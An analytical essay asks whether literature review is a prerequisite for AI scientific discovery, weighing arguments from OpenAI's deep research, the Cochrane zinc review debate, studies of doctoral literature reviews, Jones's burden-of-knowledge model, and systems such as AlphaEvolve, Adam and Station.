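# Must an AI system be able to review scientific literature before it can make discoveries?

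## What the claim says and what its terms mean

On 2 February 2025 OpenAI released deep research, an AI agent that searches the web for five to thirty minutes and then writes a report with citations. *Introducing deep research* (2025), OpenAI's announcement, says, "The ability to synthesize knowledge is a prerequisite for creating new knowledge." OpenAI therefore called the agent a significant step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company had long pictured as capable of novel scientific research.

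Human researchers usually learn a field's literature before they add to it, but it is less clear whether AI systems must do the same. Automated discovery means that an AI system produces a correct result that nobody knew before, with little human direction. Such discoveries are rare and hard to verify. If they depend on reviewing, people can judge how close AI systems are to doing research by how well they review a field, which is much easier to observe. We call this the literature-review test. If discovery doesn't depend on reviewing, the test could mislead, because a system that reviews poorly might still make discoveries and one that reviews very well might never make any.

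OpenAI gave no argument for its premise, and it did not claim that the agent made discoveries. About three weeks after the launch, Isa Fulford, who led the product with Josh Tobin, said on Sequoia Capital's podcast *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future* that the agent was very good at synthesising what it finds. She credited it with "some new insights" but said it was "not making new scientific discoveries yet". One would expect this whether discovery requires synthesis and something else or has little to do with synthesis.

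The premise's meaning depends on the phrase "synthesize knowledge". Read broadly, the phrase covers any use of earlier facts to reach a conclusion. The premise is then hard to deny, but it gives no particular importance to an agent that writes reports, since almost any reasoning system would qualify. Read narrowly, the phrase means literature synthesis: finding the relevant publications on a question, reading them, comparing them and stating what they jointly support. OpenAI's announcement includes a good example, in which a researcher asks how glassy polymers absorb mixtures of gases. Working from published sources, the agent sets out the standard equation for one gas, extends it to two and explains where the predictions fail. OpenAI put the time saved at four hours. The narrow reading makes the product relevant, but it also means the premise could be false.

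### The operations inside a literature review

*A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) divides automated research into six stages. It calls literature review the "foundational stage", and idea generation builds on it. The survey then breaks reviewing into steps for a machine, which include converting papers into usable text, ranking them by relevance, extracting findings and recording where each came from, and comparing the studies in tables.

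People who review scientific literature by hand search for studies, select which to include, read and compare them, draw a conclusion, and then identify what is still unknown. They might do this to answer a small medical question, such as whether zinc shortens a cold. *Zinc for the prevention and treatment of the common cold*, a 2024 review by ten authors, addressed that question for Cochrane, an organisation that specialises in systematic reviews of health evidence.

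The reviewers searched six bibliographic databases and two registers of clinical trials, followed up references and citations, and wrote to researchers. They included only studies that randomly assigned people to zinc or a placebo, and excluded zinc mixed with other minerals, vitamins or herbs. Thirty-four trials with 8,526 participants met these criteria, 19 on treating colds and 15 on preventing them. Reading the trials included extracting the figures, which the reviewers did independently of one another, and assessing each trial for bias. Most trials had an unclear or high risk of bias on at least one count.

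The average effect on how long a cold lasts comes from only eight of the treatment trials, with 972 participants. Zinc shortened colds by 2.37 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 4.21 days. Colds in the placebo groups lasted about a week, according to Cochrane's *Inconclusive evidence suggests zinc may slightly shorten common cold*. But the results varied widely between trials. The I² statistic, which estimates how much of that variation reflects real differences rather than chance, was 97%. The trials used different doses, ways of taking zinc and definitions of a cold. There is therefore only low-certainty evidence that zinc may shorten a cold that has already begun, and zinc probably makes minor side effects more common.

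As for what is still unknown, Medical Xpress (2024) quoted Susan Wieland, the review's senior author, as wanting further trials of the most promising types and doses of zinc, with standardised methods and outcomes that matter to patients.

All of this takes judgment. Hemilä and Chalker (2024), in *Shortcomings in the Cochrane review on zinc for the common cold (2024)*, examined largely the same trials and found "very strong evidence" that zinc lozenges shorten colds in adults. They objected that the Cochrane average combined lozenges with nasal zinc, at doses that differed more than 4,000-fold, and combined a trial in children with trials in adults. They also objected that it left out an eligible trial without giving a reason. They preferred percentages to days because a one-day cold cannot be shortened by 2.37 days. Their revised estimate is that zinc shortens colds by 37%, with an interval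 from 27% to 46%.

For a week-long cold, 37% is about 2.6 days, which is close to Cochrane's own estimate. The two teams nearly agree on the size of the effect but disagree about how far to trust it, because they disagree about which trials should be grouped together. Hemilä and Chalker had both published favourable analyses of zinc before, which is a reason for caution but does not answer their objections.

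An AI system can fail at one of these operations and manage the others. Finding a paper, for example, is evidently a separate ability from using it. *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a benchmark for conversational agents, includes a condition that gives the agent every document a task strictly requires, so any remaining failure lies in using the documents rather than finding them. *DRBench Pro* (2026) scores report-writing agents on both the material they retrieve and the finished report. Qwen3.8 Max, the model that kept the most, carried 65.6% of the knowledge it had retrieved into its report. Some of the omissions may be sensible, since a report need not include everything.

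### Recall, retrieval, ablation and automatic checkers

Two numbers describe how well a search works. Recall is the share of all relevant items that the search found, and precision is the share of found items that are relevant. (The JBI guidance for reviewers also uses "sensitivity" for recall and, more loosely, "specificity" for precision.) A broader search raises recall but also returns more irrelevant items. *Search strategy development*, by Arber, Wood and Miller, cites an examination of 94 health reviews in which precision was typically about 3%, or roughly three relevant records in every hundred.

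Precision is easy to compute once somebody has screened the results, but computing recall requires a list of everything relevant, which nobody has. Searchers instead use checks such as whether a search finds the papers they already know. But a claim of novelty depends on recall, because a single missed paper may already contain the supposed discovery. In October 2025, OpenAI staff learned that solutions they had announced to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős were already in print.

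A language model can draw on publications in two ways. Parametric knowledge is what the model absorbed in training and holds in its numerical weights; retrieval means looking documents up while working on a task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the difference in terms of probability. From parametric knowledge alone, the probability that the model gives answer *a* to question *q* is simply P(*a* | *q*). With retrieval from a collection of documents *D*, it becomes a weighted average over the documents *d* in that collection:

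Σ P(*a* | *q*, *d*) × P(*d* | *q*, *D*)

Here P(*d* | *q*, *D*) is the probability that the search step picks document *d*, and P(*a* | *q*, *d*) is the probability of answer *a* once the model has that document. A good answer therefore requires a search that favours the right documents and a model that uses them well. According to the same guide, a model without retrieval tends to produce plausible falsehoods outside what it reliably knows, has no information about papers that appeared after its training ended, and knows little about specialised or private material.

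The formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide* describes a single round of looking things up, but deep research agents go through many. *SAGE* (2026) describes an agent that chooses at each step whether to reason, issue another query or give a final answer based on everything gathered so far. *SearchArt* (2026) contrasts such agents with conventional language models, which answer mainly from parametric knowledge. That knowledge is enough for many tasks. Fulford told Sequoia Capital that for coding she would usually pick a model without the research agent, because coding rarely requires more than the model knows from its training.

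An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system and measures the loss in performance. *AblationBench* (2025), a test of whether language models can plan ablations, describes their purpose as attributing a method's performance to its major components, and it allows for changing a component as well as removing it. Switching off web search is an easy way to measure what retrieval contributes, but the model's weights still hold whatever it absorbed from papers in training. To remove that knowledge reliably, somebody would have to train a new model on a different body of text.

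An automatic checker is a program that scores or verifies a candidate answer without human judgement. For example, a proof checker accepts a formal mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules, and a timing program can measure whether a new algorithm runs faster than an old one. With a checker, a system can try thousands of candidates and keep the ones that pass. No such program exists for the zinc question, where the check is a trial on people with colds. A checker can establish that an answer is correct or scores well, but not that it is new.

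### Four meanings of "prerequisite"

If OpenAI's premise is read as a logical claim, it means that no discovery is possible without literature synthesis. One clear counterexample would refute this, namely a correct new result from a system that had synthesised no literature on the way to it. Clear cases are hard to find, but Hemilä and Chalker describe a possible one in the history of the zinc lozenge. A three-year-old girl with leukaemia let a zinc tablet dissolve in her mouth instead of swallowing it, and her cold symptoms disappeared within hours. Her father, George Eby, then ran a randomised trial. The idea came from an accident rather than a review, but the case is not a clear counterexample because researchers still dispute how well the lozenges work, and Eby may have read a good deal before he designed the trial.

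Parametric knowledge, which a model absorbs in training, makes it hard to find a clear counterexample among AI systems. A language model that never opens a paper during a task may have absorbed thousands in training, and a defender of the premise can reply that the synthesis took place then. A clear counterexample needs either a system whose training left out the field's papers or an agreement that absorbing text in training is not reviewing. That agreement seems right if synthesis means finding particular publications and comparing them, but discovery may still depend on the literature more loosely.

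The practical reading of the claim is weaker and harder to refute. On this reading, a system can make discoveries without synthesizing the literature, but too slowly or at too great an expense to matter, because it wastes effort on dead ends and on results already in print. A single discovery made without reading is compatible with this, since it may have been lucky or very expensive. A controlled comparison would refute the claim if the same system, with the same budget and across many problems, reached as many correct new results without access to the literature as with it. The outcome could well differ between fields, because a wrong guess wastes less effort where an automatic checker can quickly reject it.

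"Prerequisite" can also refer to the order in which abilities develop. In this sense, the claim is that AI systems become competent at reviewing literature before they become capable of discovery. A single exception would not refute it, just as most children crawl before they walk even though some never crawl. The claim would be refuted if, over several generations of systems, reliable discovery regularly came first. Judging this fairly would require deciding in advance what counts as competent reviewing.

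The order of steps in a research project is poor evidence of the order in which an AI system must gain abilities. Tie and colleagues place literature review at the start of the research process, yet in their history of the field, developers concentrated on preparing and running experiments in 2022 and 2023, and literature synthesis matured only in 2024. This shows that the two orders can differ, but the history covers only which tasks people automated, and automating an experiment is not yet making a discovery.

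The literature-review test relies on the predictive meaning of the claim, that a good score on reviewing predicts ability at research. This can hold even if research doesn't depend on reviewing, since both abilities might rise together simply because newer models are better at most things. A brilliant discoverer that reviews badly would be a single exception, so refuting the predictive claim would take a large set of systems whose review scores did not predict their later research results. The scores might also predict research ability but add nothing to a general measure of capability, in which case the test would be valid but unnecessary. Even if research does depend on reviewing, the scores might not be useful for prediction. If every system being compared already reviews well enough, the scores could fail to pick out the discoverers even though the ability is indispensable.

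### Necessity, sufficiency and three positions

A condition is necessary if the result never occurs without it, and sufficient if its presence guarantees the result. OpenAI claimed that synthesis is necessary for discovery. Whether it is also "a significant step" depends on how much work remains once a system can synthesise, and OpenAI didn't state what it assumed about that. The step is large if synthesis is the hard part. If synthesis is necessary in the way that literacy is necessary for writing novels, the step is real but most of the work remains.

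In the zinc dispute, whether reviewing the literature is sufficient for a discovery depends on which side is right. If Cochrane's reviewers are right, even a perfect reading of all 34 trials can only identify what is still unknown, and the question stays open until somebody runs better trials. If Hemilä and Chalker are right, the published trials already contained the answer, and a better comparison was enough to find it.

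There are three positions on whether discovery depends on literature review. The view closest to OpenAI's sentence is that literature synthesis must come first, because a system that cannot establish what people already know cannot reliably add to it. A rival view is that a system can make discoveries without reviewing the literature wherever it can generate candidate answers and test them. A third view is that reviewing and discovering are different skills, so progress in one is weak evidence of progress in the other.

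## The argument that literature synthesis must come first

Long before anyone applied the idea to machines, people who train researchers argued that reading comes first. There are four independent arguments for this view. The first is that a researcher needs to know a field to pick a question worth asking. The second is that knowledge keeps accumulating, so newcomers have more to learn before they can add anything. The third is that research projects start with reading. The fourth is that OpenAI released an agent that writes reviews before it claimed to have one that does research.

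### Knowing a field well enough to choose a question

In *Scholars Before Researchers*, a paper about doctoral students in education, Boote and Beile (2005) stated the claim strongly: "A researcher cannot perform significant research without first understanding the literature in the field." They argued that good research advances a field's collective understanding, and that nobody can do this without knowing what earlier studies did, where those studies are weak and what they might mean. They also argued that sophisticated methods are of little use to someone studying an unproductive problem.

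They also thought the need varies between fields. A review is easier to put together where researchers share a body of accepted knowledge and agree on the main problems. Education has few such areas, so students have to build the foundation themselves. By that reasoning, the argument should be weaker in fields such as mathematics, where people keep lists of open problems.

Boote and Beile sampled 30 education dissertations from 2000 at three American universities and scored the literature reviews in 12 of them on a 12-item rubric. The items included whether the student had justified the choice of studies, separated what the field had done from what it still needed to do, and criticised earlier methods. Average scores were low, and the worst reviews were "mere disjointed summaries of a haphazard collection of literature".

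Boote and Beile found evidence that students review literature badly, but they did not score the students' research, so they did not show that bad reviewing leads to bad research. All 12 students received their doctorates. We can't tell from the scores whether their committees had low standards, as Boote and Beile believe, or whether a student can do acceptable research despite a poor review.

Boote and Beile cite two other studies that are more relevant to the question. One analyzed 369 criticisms that reviewers made of 58 manuscripts submitted to an education journal. The most common criticisms were about methods, while 29 were about the literature review. Boote and Beile speculate that authors who knew their field better might also have avoided some of the methodological problems.

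Mullins and Kiley interviewed experienced dissertation examiners in Australia. The examiners usually expected a dissertation to pass, but when they met a poor literature review, they checked the methods, analysis and conclusions much more carefully. This is some evidence that experienced judges find the literature-review test useful for assessing people. However, an examiner who looks harder will also find more faults, so the test could seem to work even if reviewing and research ability were unrelated.

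Understanding a literature is also different from reviewing it. Boote and Beile use the two ideas interchangeably, but they also report research-synthesis scholar Harris Cooper's observation that experts often find relevant work by talking to leading researchers, whereas novices rely on databases and indexes. The experts presumably understand their fields very well, but they didn't gain that understanding through the systematic search that a review involves. Significant research seems much more likely to require understanding the literature than reviewing it.

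In a 2006 reply, Joseph Maxwell agreed that most dissertation reviews are poor and that students need to learn to find, analyse and integrate research, but he objected to the words "thorough" and "comprehensive". A published review article is a review *of* research, which surveys a field for its own sake. Maxwell argued that dissertations mostly need a review *for* research, which serves one particular study and so has to discuss relevant work but doesn't have to cover the whole field.

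The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Boote and Beile call it naive to try to cover everything ever written on a topic, and their criteria for coverage, borrowed from another author, include relevance as well as comprehensiveness. They could reasonably reply that a student who has read only narrowly may not be able to tell what is relevant.

Still, Maxwell's distinction matters for OpenAI's premise. OpenAI's deep research agent mainly produces reviews of research. If a discovery needs only a review for research, a system could write poor surveys and still find the five papers that its own experiment depends on. Scores for thorough reports would then understate how ready it was. (Claims of novelty, which depend on recall, are an exception.)

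The argument is about choosing questions, and an AI system doesn't always choose its own. If a mathematician gives a model an open problem, someone still had to read the literature to know the problem was worth posing, but the mathematician has already done that. Questions can also come from accidents, as George Eby's question about zinc lozenges did. So the argument applies most strongly to a system that has to choose its own questions, which is the kind people usually imagine when they talk about automated discovery.

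### The growing cost of reaching the frontier

Isaac Newton wrote that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. The economist Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, added that one must first climb up their backs, and that the climb gets harder as the body of knowledge grows. Inventors can respond by studying for longer, which leaves less of their lives for inventing, or by specialising more narrowly, which makes them rely on colleagues for what they don't know.

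Jones illustrates the need for colleagues with the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and Stan Mazor helped him develop it, but neither really knew how to turn their design into a working chip. Federico Faggin did, and he may have been the only person in the world who did.

Jones makes the trade-off precise with a model. An inventor chooses a field and a breadth of expertise *b*, which is roughly the share of the field's underlying knowledge that she will master. If the field's knowledge has depth *D*, her education costs

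*E* = (*b* × *D*)^ε

where ε is a positive number that sets how steeply the cost rises. More breadth gives her more ideas, because she has more facts and methods to combine. But the same breadth costs more in a deeper field. Rearranging the equation gives *b* = *E*^(1/ε) / *D*, so if depth grows faster than additional education can make up for, each generation of inventors is narrower than the last. The model also assumes that carrying out an idea takes all of the field's underlying knowledge. An inventor who has mastered 40% of it therefore needs a team of three.

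The evidence comes from American patents, including 2.1 million granted between 1975 and 1999. Over that period the average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Inventors' age at first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade, and the chance that a solo inventor would switch technical fields between one patent and the next fell by about 6% per decade.

Jones also compared fields, measuring the knowledge behind a patent by counting the earlier patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on. Patents with more knowledge behind them had larger teams, and their solo inventors were less likely to change fields. Surprisingly, the age at first invention hardly varied, and was about 29 in 31 of 36 technical categories.

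In the model, people in deep fields don't study for longer than people in other fields, because people choose fields partly by what they can expect to earn. They avoid fields with more to learn until the lack of competition there makes up for the extra learning. Lifetime income and the amount of education therefore end up equal across fields, and people in deeper fields specialise more instead. This account is more specific than the general idea that there is more to learn nowadays, and it counts in the model's favour that it explains an odd result.

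Jones could find birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and those he found weren't a random sample. Teams might also have grown for other reasons, such as cheaper communication. And his model predicts much the same effect on economic growth as the rival theory that the easy ideas have run out, so we can't tell which is right from growth figures alone.

More importantly for OpenAI's premise, Jones assumes, rather than shows, that an idea needs all of its field's underlying knowledge. His findings concern how people respond to the burden of learning. Even under his assumption, no single person has to know everything, as long as the team does. A group of specialised AI agents could presumably divide up the knowledge in the same way. Jones also uses "education" to mean everything that brings someone to the frontier, most of which is not literature review.

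It's also doubtful that machines face this burden in anything like the same form. In the model, the burden arises because people are born knowing little, learn slowly, and can't easily transfer what they know to anyone else. But a developer can train a language model once and then run many copies, each with everything the original learned. Reading is also faster for machines, since the deep research agent could get through hundreds of online sources in half an hour. In *How Far Are AI Scientists from Changing the World?*, Xie, Weng and colleagues (2025) name limited time and cognitive capacity as reasons why people review slowly and know only narrow areas, and they expect AI systems to escape at least some of these limits.

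Machines may still have to learn what is already known before they can make discoveries, and simply do it faster, as a defender of the premise can argue. But if so, a shortage of knowledge is probably not what holds them back. In Jones's model, wider expertise brings more ideas. Language models have been trained on a far wider range of writing than any inventor has read, so if breadth were the main thing they lacked, they should have produced many inventions as soon as their training ended. Yet Isa Fulford acknowledged that deep research was making no scientific discoveries in its first weeks.

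The model's knowledge may have been too shallow, or it may have been poor at combining what it knew. The first explanation would give the argument some support, since a system with shallow knowledge might need to read specialist papers closely before it could contribute. But if the model was poor at combining what it knew, more reading would not have fixed the problem.

### The order of stages in automated research

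Designers of AI systems for research tend to put reading first, and surveys of the field describe this order as more than a convention. Xie and colleagues define four levels of ability for an "AI Scientist", their term for a system that carries out research. Level 1 is knowledge acquisition, which they call the foundational capability and define as retrieving, reviewing and comprehending existing scientific literature without help. Level 2 is generating ideas, Level 3 is testing them, and Level 4 is using feedback to improve the system's own research abilities.

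They justify this order by analogy with people, who have traditionally begun with "observation and learning", then formed hypotheses and tested them. But the definition of Level 1 mentions only literature and leaves out observation. A person who notices something strange in a laboratory has begun a research project in the traditional way without reading any papers. If the human path is the model, it supports starting with some source of information about the world, and published papers are only one such source.

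Tie and colleagues have a somewhat better reason for starting with literature review, because their idea generator works from the review's output. The later stages of such a system do depend on the review, but only because someone connected the parts that way. Another designer could give the idea generator experimental data, or a list of problems that people want solved.

Not all existing systems find their own literature. Xie and colleagues mention CodeScientist, which develops its ideas from a list of papers that the user supplies. It still relies on literature, but it generates ideas at Level 2 while a person does part of the work of Level 1.

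In *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of developments up to June 2026, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead put idea generation first and literature review second. One of their categories is idea generation from a language model's internal knowledge alone. They add that research is "not strictly linear", since criticism from reviewers can send a project back for more experiments. Human researchers don't keep to a fixed order either. Boote and Beile complain that some doctoral students write their literature review after settling on a problem and a method.

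Even if every survey put literature synthesis first, that wouldn't show that later stages depend on it. A scientific paper begins with its abstract, but its results would be just as true without one. Only an ablation of the literature review could show dependence, because a taxonomy just sorts systems by the stages they cover. Tie and colleagues found that most systems are good at two or three of the six stages and immature at the rest, which suggests that developers can make progress on some stages without waiting for the others.

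Kong and colleagues do give one reason why the early stages matter, whatever their order. Ideas turn into experiments and experiments turn into claims, so an early error can grow as the work proceeds. A system that has misunderstood what is already known might use all its resources on a question with a published answer. This is a good reason to want the literature reviewed well, but a weaker reason to insist on a review whatever its quality, because an automated review can itself introduce the error. If a review wrongly reports that an approach has failed, the system may never try it, and would have been better off without the review.

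### From report writer to research intern

OpenAI's own history seems to support its premise. It released the deep research agent, which synthesises information, in February 2025. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a livestream that it was plausible the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (TechRadar, *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*). On 6 September 2026, 19 months after releasing deep research, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements it had reached the first goal.

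But OpenAI defines a research intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human ...". The tasks include some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The definition doesn't require the intern to discover anything new, and someone else has already chosen the problem, which Boote and Beile thought was the part of the work that depends most on knowing the literature.

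The evidence for the milestone is mostly about coding. By mid-August 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation used more than $600 of computation a day on coding agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. For each day a person worked, agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although the company's computing power had also grown a lot.

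OpenAI also sorted the agents' work with a scheme from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The scheme divides AI research and development into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Literature review is not among them. Some reading may fall under analysis, which includes looking at work from outside the company, but reading is evidently not the basis for the other phases in this scheme. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

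So it seems more likely that the intern and deep research both came from the same general improvement in OpenAI's models than that one led to the other. OpenAI trained deep research with the same reinforcement learning methods it had used for o1, its first reasoning model. (Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts at a task.) If the same kind of training also makes models better at long coding tasks, the two abilities would appear within a few years of each other whether or not one depends on the other.

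The order in which a company releases products also reflects what it can sell. OpenAI offered deep research to people in finance, policy and engineering, and to shoppers comparing cars and appliances. The market for reports is much larger than the market for AI research assistants that need supervision, so a company might well release the report writer first even if both were equally hard to build.

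OpenAI's sequence is some evidence for the premise. A system that made discoveries reliably while the company's agents still couldn't write a decent review would have counted against it, and OpenAI announced no such system. But a single company's history would probably have looked much the same if the premise were false, so comparing the histories of several developers would be a better test. The sequence is also incomplete, because the argument depends on the automated researcher, which OpenAI's timetable doesn't expect until March 2028.

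### Which kind of prerequisite the arguments support

None of these arguments supports the logical meaning of "prerequisite", on which no discovery is possible without literature synthesis. Boote and Beile come close to asserting it when they write that a researcher "cannot" do significant research without understanding the field. But later in the article they say that significant research without "productive insight into the field" is "unlikely if not impossible", which is a weaker claim, and one about insight. Their reasons support the practical meaning, that people who don't know the literature waste effort on poor questions. The Australian examiners relied on the predictive meaning when they treated a bad review as a warning about the rest of the dissertation, but interviews about their habits can't show how often the warning was right.

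Jones also supports the practical meaning and offers the best evidence of the four, though it is evidence about people. The burden he describes is much lighter for a system that developers can copy and that reads hundreds of sources in minutes. AI systems can therefore meet the requirement more easily, but meeting it is also a weaker sign that they are close to discovery.

The order of stages in a workflow doesn't by itself support any of the four meanings. Kong and colleagues' point that errors grow as the work proceeds supports the practical meaning, at least for systems that review accurately. The levels that Xie and colleagues propose amount to the developmental claim that systems acquire the ability to review before the ability to discover, but the analogy with human researchers is weak support for it. OpenAI's progress from report writer to intern also fits the developmental meaning,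 but only weakly while people assign the intern's tasks.

The practical meaning is therefore the one worth taking seriously, especially for someone like a doctoral student, who may lose years of work to a badly chosen question.

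## The argument that discovery can do without literature review

The argument for doing without literature review is that a system can generate and test candidate answers instead of reading, provided an automatic checker can score them. Reading first makes much less sense when testing a bad idea takes a fraction of a second instead of years. The system doesn't need to know which approaches other people have tried, because it can quickly try them again.

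The claim is only about finding correct results. Somebody still has to compare a result with earlier work to learn whether it is new, but they can do that after the result is found.

### The loop of proposing and scoring

The best-known systems of this kind come from Google DeepMind. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues described FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2024), and AlphaEvolve succeeded it in 2025. Both search for computer programs that produce good answers, instead of writing the answers directly.

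In AlphaEvolve, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, a person first supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which serves as the automatic checker. The system then repeats a cycle:

1. It picks earlier programs from a database and shows them to a language model, which proposes a changed version.
2. It compiles and runs the new program.
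3. The evaluator scores the result.
4. If the program is correct and ranks near the top, it goes into the database. Otherwise the system discards it.
5. The next round draws on the updated database, where the system deliberately keeps some variety so that the search doesn't get stuck on one early success.

No step involves opening a paper, although DeepEvolve, a later system, adds a literature search to a loop like this one.

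FunSearch's best-known result concerns the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions along each dimension, without any three lying on a line. In eight dimensions, the largest such set that mathematicians had found contained 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512. A computer can check this result just by counting the points and looking for lines.

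### From 49 multiplications to 48

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications, four for each of the 16 entries in the answer. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 by 4 matrix is a 2 by 2 grid of 2 by 2 blocks, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48.

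The saving of one multiplication compounds in larger matrices, because they divide repeatedly into 4 by 4 grids of blocks. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns divides this way six times. Multiplying two of them takes 64⁶ (about 68.7 billion) multiplications by the schoolbook method, 49⁶ (13.8 billion) by Strassen's and 48⁶ (12.2 billion) by AlphaEvolve's. For *N* by *N* matrices, the number of multiplications grows roughly as *N*^2.807 with Strassen's method and, as *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calculates, *N*^2.792 with AlphaEvolve's. These counts leave out additions, which also take time.

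The problem suits this kind of search because answers are easy to check. A 48-multiplication method consists of 48 products and the weights that combine them into the answer. Each product multiplies a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix by a weighted sum of entries from the second. Expanding the method gives one coefficient for every combination of an entry from the first matrix, an entry from the second and an entry of the answer, or 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 coefficients. The method is correct if 64 particular coefficients equal 1 and the rest equal 0. A computer can check this almost instantly without consulting the literature.

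AlphaEvolve evolved programs to search for the weights instead of guessing them directly. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* reports that, across 54 matrix sizes, these programs matched the best known result in 38 cases and beat it in 14. The evaluator could count the multiplications in every case, but telling the 14 improvements from the 38 ties required a table of published records.

Researchers soon improved on the 4 by 4 result. The original method used complex numbers, but *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) gave a version without them. By September 2026, *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive 4x4x4:48 algorithms into practice* (2026) included a version that works in any number system where 2 has an inverse and uses 204 operations, such as additions, besides the 48 multiplications.

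*ResearchEVO* (2026), which presents a rival system, criticizes AlphaEvolve's method as a set of coefficients "whose optimality no human can explain". That description seems fair, but the criticism is about understanding the method, which is correct whether or not anyone can explain it.

### Silver and Sutton on learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton gave a more general reason to expect discoveries from trial and error. They argued that a system can become competent at much of what people do by imitating human writing, but that new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie beyond what people have written. They concluded that systems should learn mainly by acting and observing the consequences.

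They wanted rewards to come from measurable effects in the world, because a system can't learn strategies that people underrate if people judge in advance whether its actions look promising. They also warned that imitation passes on mistakes. A system that had learned to reason from the writing of an earlier century would have learned that century's mistaken physics too, and only contact with the world could correct it.

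One of their examples was AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for proving theorems. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written, then produced about 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

Silver and Sutton are right that reading can't supply an observation nobody has made. But what people have written doesn't limit discovery as strictly as they suggest, because known facts can have consequences that nobody has noticed. If Hemilä and Chalker are right about zinc, for instance, the published trials already contained the answer. Silver and Sutton's argument is also about how a system should learn, so someone could accept it and still want the system to look things up. And AlphaProof started with 100,000 human proofs, so it is a better example of going beyond human knowledge than of starting without it.

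### Adam and its successor

AlphaEvolve and FunSearch rely on language models trained on enormous amounts of text, but the robot scientist Adam, which Ross King and his colleagues put into service at the end of 2005, had none. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) calls Adam the first machine to make novel scientific discoveries through cycles of hypothesis and physical experiment.

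Adam worked on baker's yeast. Biologists knew that yeast must contain certain enzymes, but not which genes encode them. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* reports that Adam used a logical model of yeast metabolism, a database of genes and enzymes, and searches for similar genes in other organisms. If a gene in another organism was known to encode one of these enzymes, a similar yeast gene became a candidate.

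Each of Adam's hypotheses paired one gene with one class of enzyme. Adam tested them by growing yeast, revised their probabilities and chose the next experiment. *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* reports that people only had to maintain the equipment and replenish supplies. *Boolean matrix logic programming for active learning of gene functions* reports that this way of choosing experiments did much better than random choice in the project's early work.

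Adam might have done worse with more knowledge. Gower, Korovin and colleagues (2024), in *The Use of AI-Robotic Systems for Scientific Discovery*, attribute its success partly to its designers leaving out many facts about yeast. The resulting small theory was manageable and led only to hypotheses that the robot could test.

Not reading the literature also limited Adam. In *The Automation of Science* (2009), King's team compared Adam's conclusions with the literature and found that six of its hypotheses already had strong published evidence. Adam had treated those questions as open because its database was incomplete.

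The group's newer system starts from about 60,000 recorded relations between yeast genes, traits, chemicals and metabolism. Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, describe how a program searches these relations for patterns, which it expresses as logical rules. A regression then links the rules to measured levels of amino acids in yeast strains that each lack one gene. This produced 1,933 hypotheses. One pattern, for example, was that strains with low resistance to lithium tend to contain less arginine, so adding arginine might protect yeast from lithium. (It didn't.)

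GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, designed the experiments, and robots carried out most of the work. People prepared solutions, moved some plates and files, and checked the plans for safety. The team examined nine hypotheses, one of them with data it already had. In three cases, the effect on growth went in the predicted direction and a control suggested that it was specific to the added nutrient. Arginine, for instance, made caffeine more toxic to yeast. In another of the three, the system predicted from its own earlier results that a compound called aminoadipate would protect yeast from formic acid. The compound gave partial protection, which Brunnsåker and colleagues believe nobody had shown before.

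Neither system searches for papers, reads them or compares them, but both depend on databases that other people compiled, partly from published work. The newer system uses only relations from systematic studies of mutants, which are closer to raw data than to the conclusions of a review. Still, someone had to collect and organise them. These cases are good evidence that a system can make modest discoveries without being able to review literature, but they provide little evidence that it could do so if nobody had organised the existing knowledge.

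### Research with the web switched off

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) tested language-model agents on questions where no score guides the agents. In its environment, Station, six agents choose their own research directions, run experiments and write papers over 300 rounds.

For their main test, Du and Chung gave the agents the research questions from three recent machine-learning papers and the materials for experiments, but withheld the papers' findings and web access. Station recovered 62.7% of the findings on average, compared with 15.4% for OpenAI's Codex with multiple agents and 14.4% to 20.6% for versions of another system, AI Scientist-v2. A language model judged whether each report contained each finding. In a sample of 66 judgments, it agreed with an author of one of the original papers on 64.

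The agents could not see any outside literature, but they built up a small literature of their own. They submitted papers to an archive, where an automated reviewer decided which to accept, and other agents could read and cite the accepted ones. Before starting a project, an agent had to send a supervising agent a proposal that surveyed the archive and cited at least five papers, if there were enough. But new agents had no access to the archive for their first 20 rounds.

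So Station shows that agents can do without searching human literature during a project, but not that they can do without reviewing earlier work. When Du and Chung removed the supervisor and the periodic prompts to reflect on progress, recovery on one task fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. They left the archive in place, so we don't know how much it contributed.

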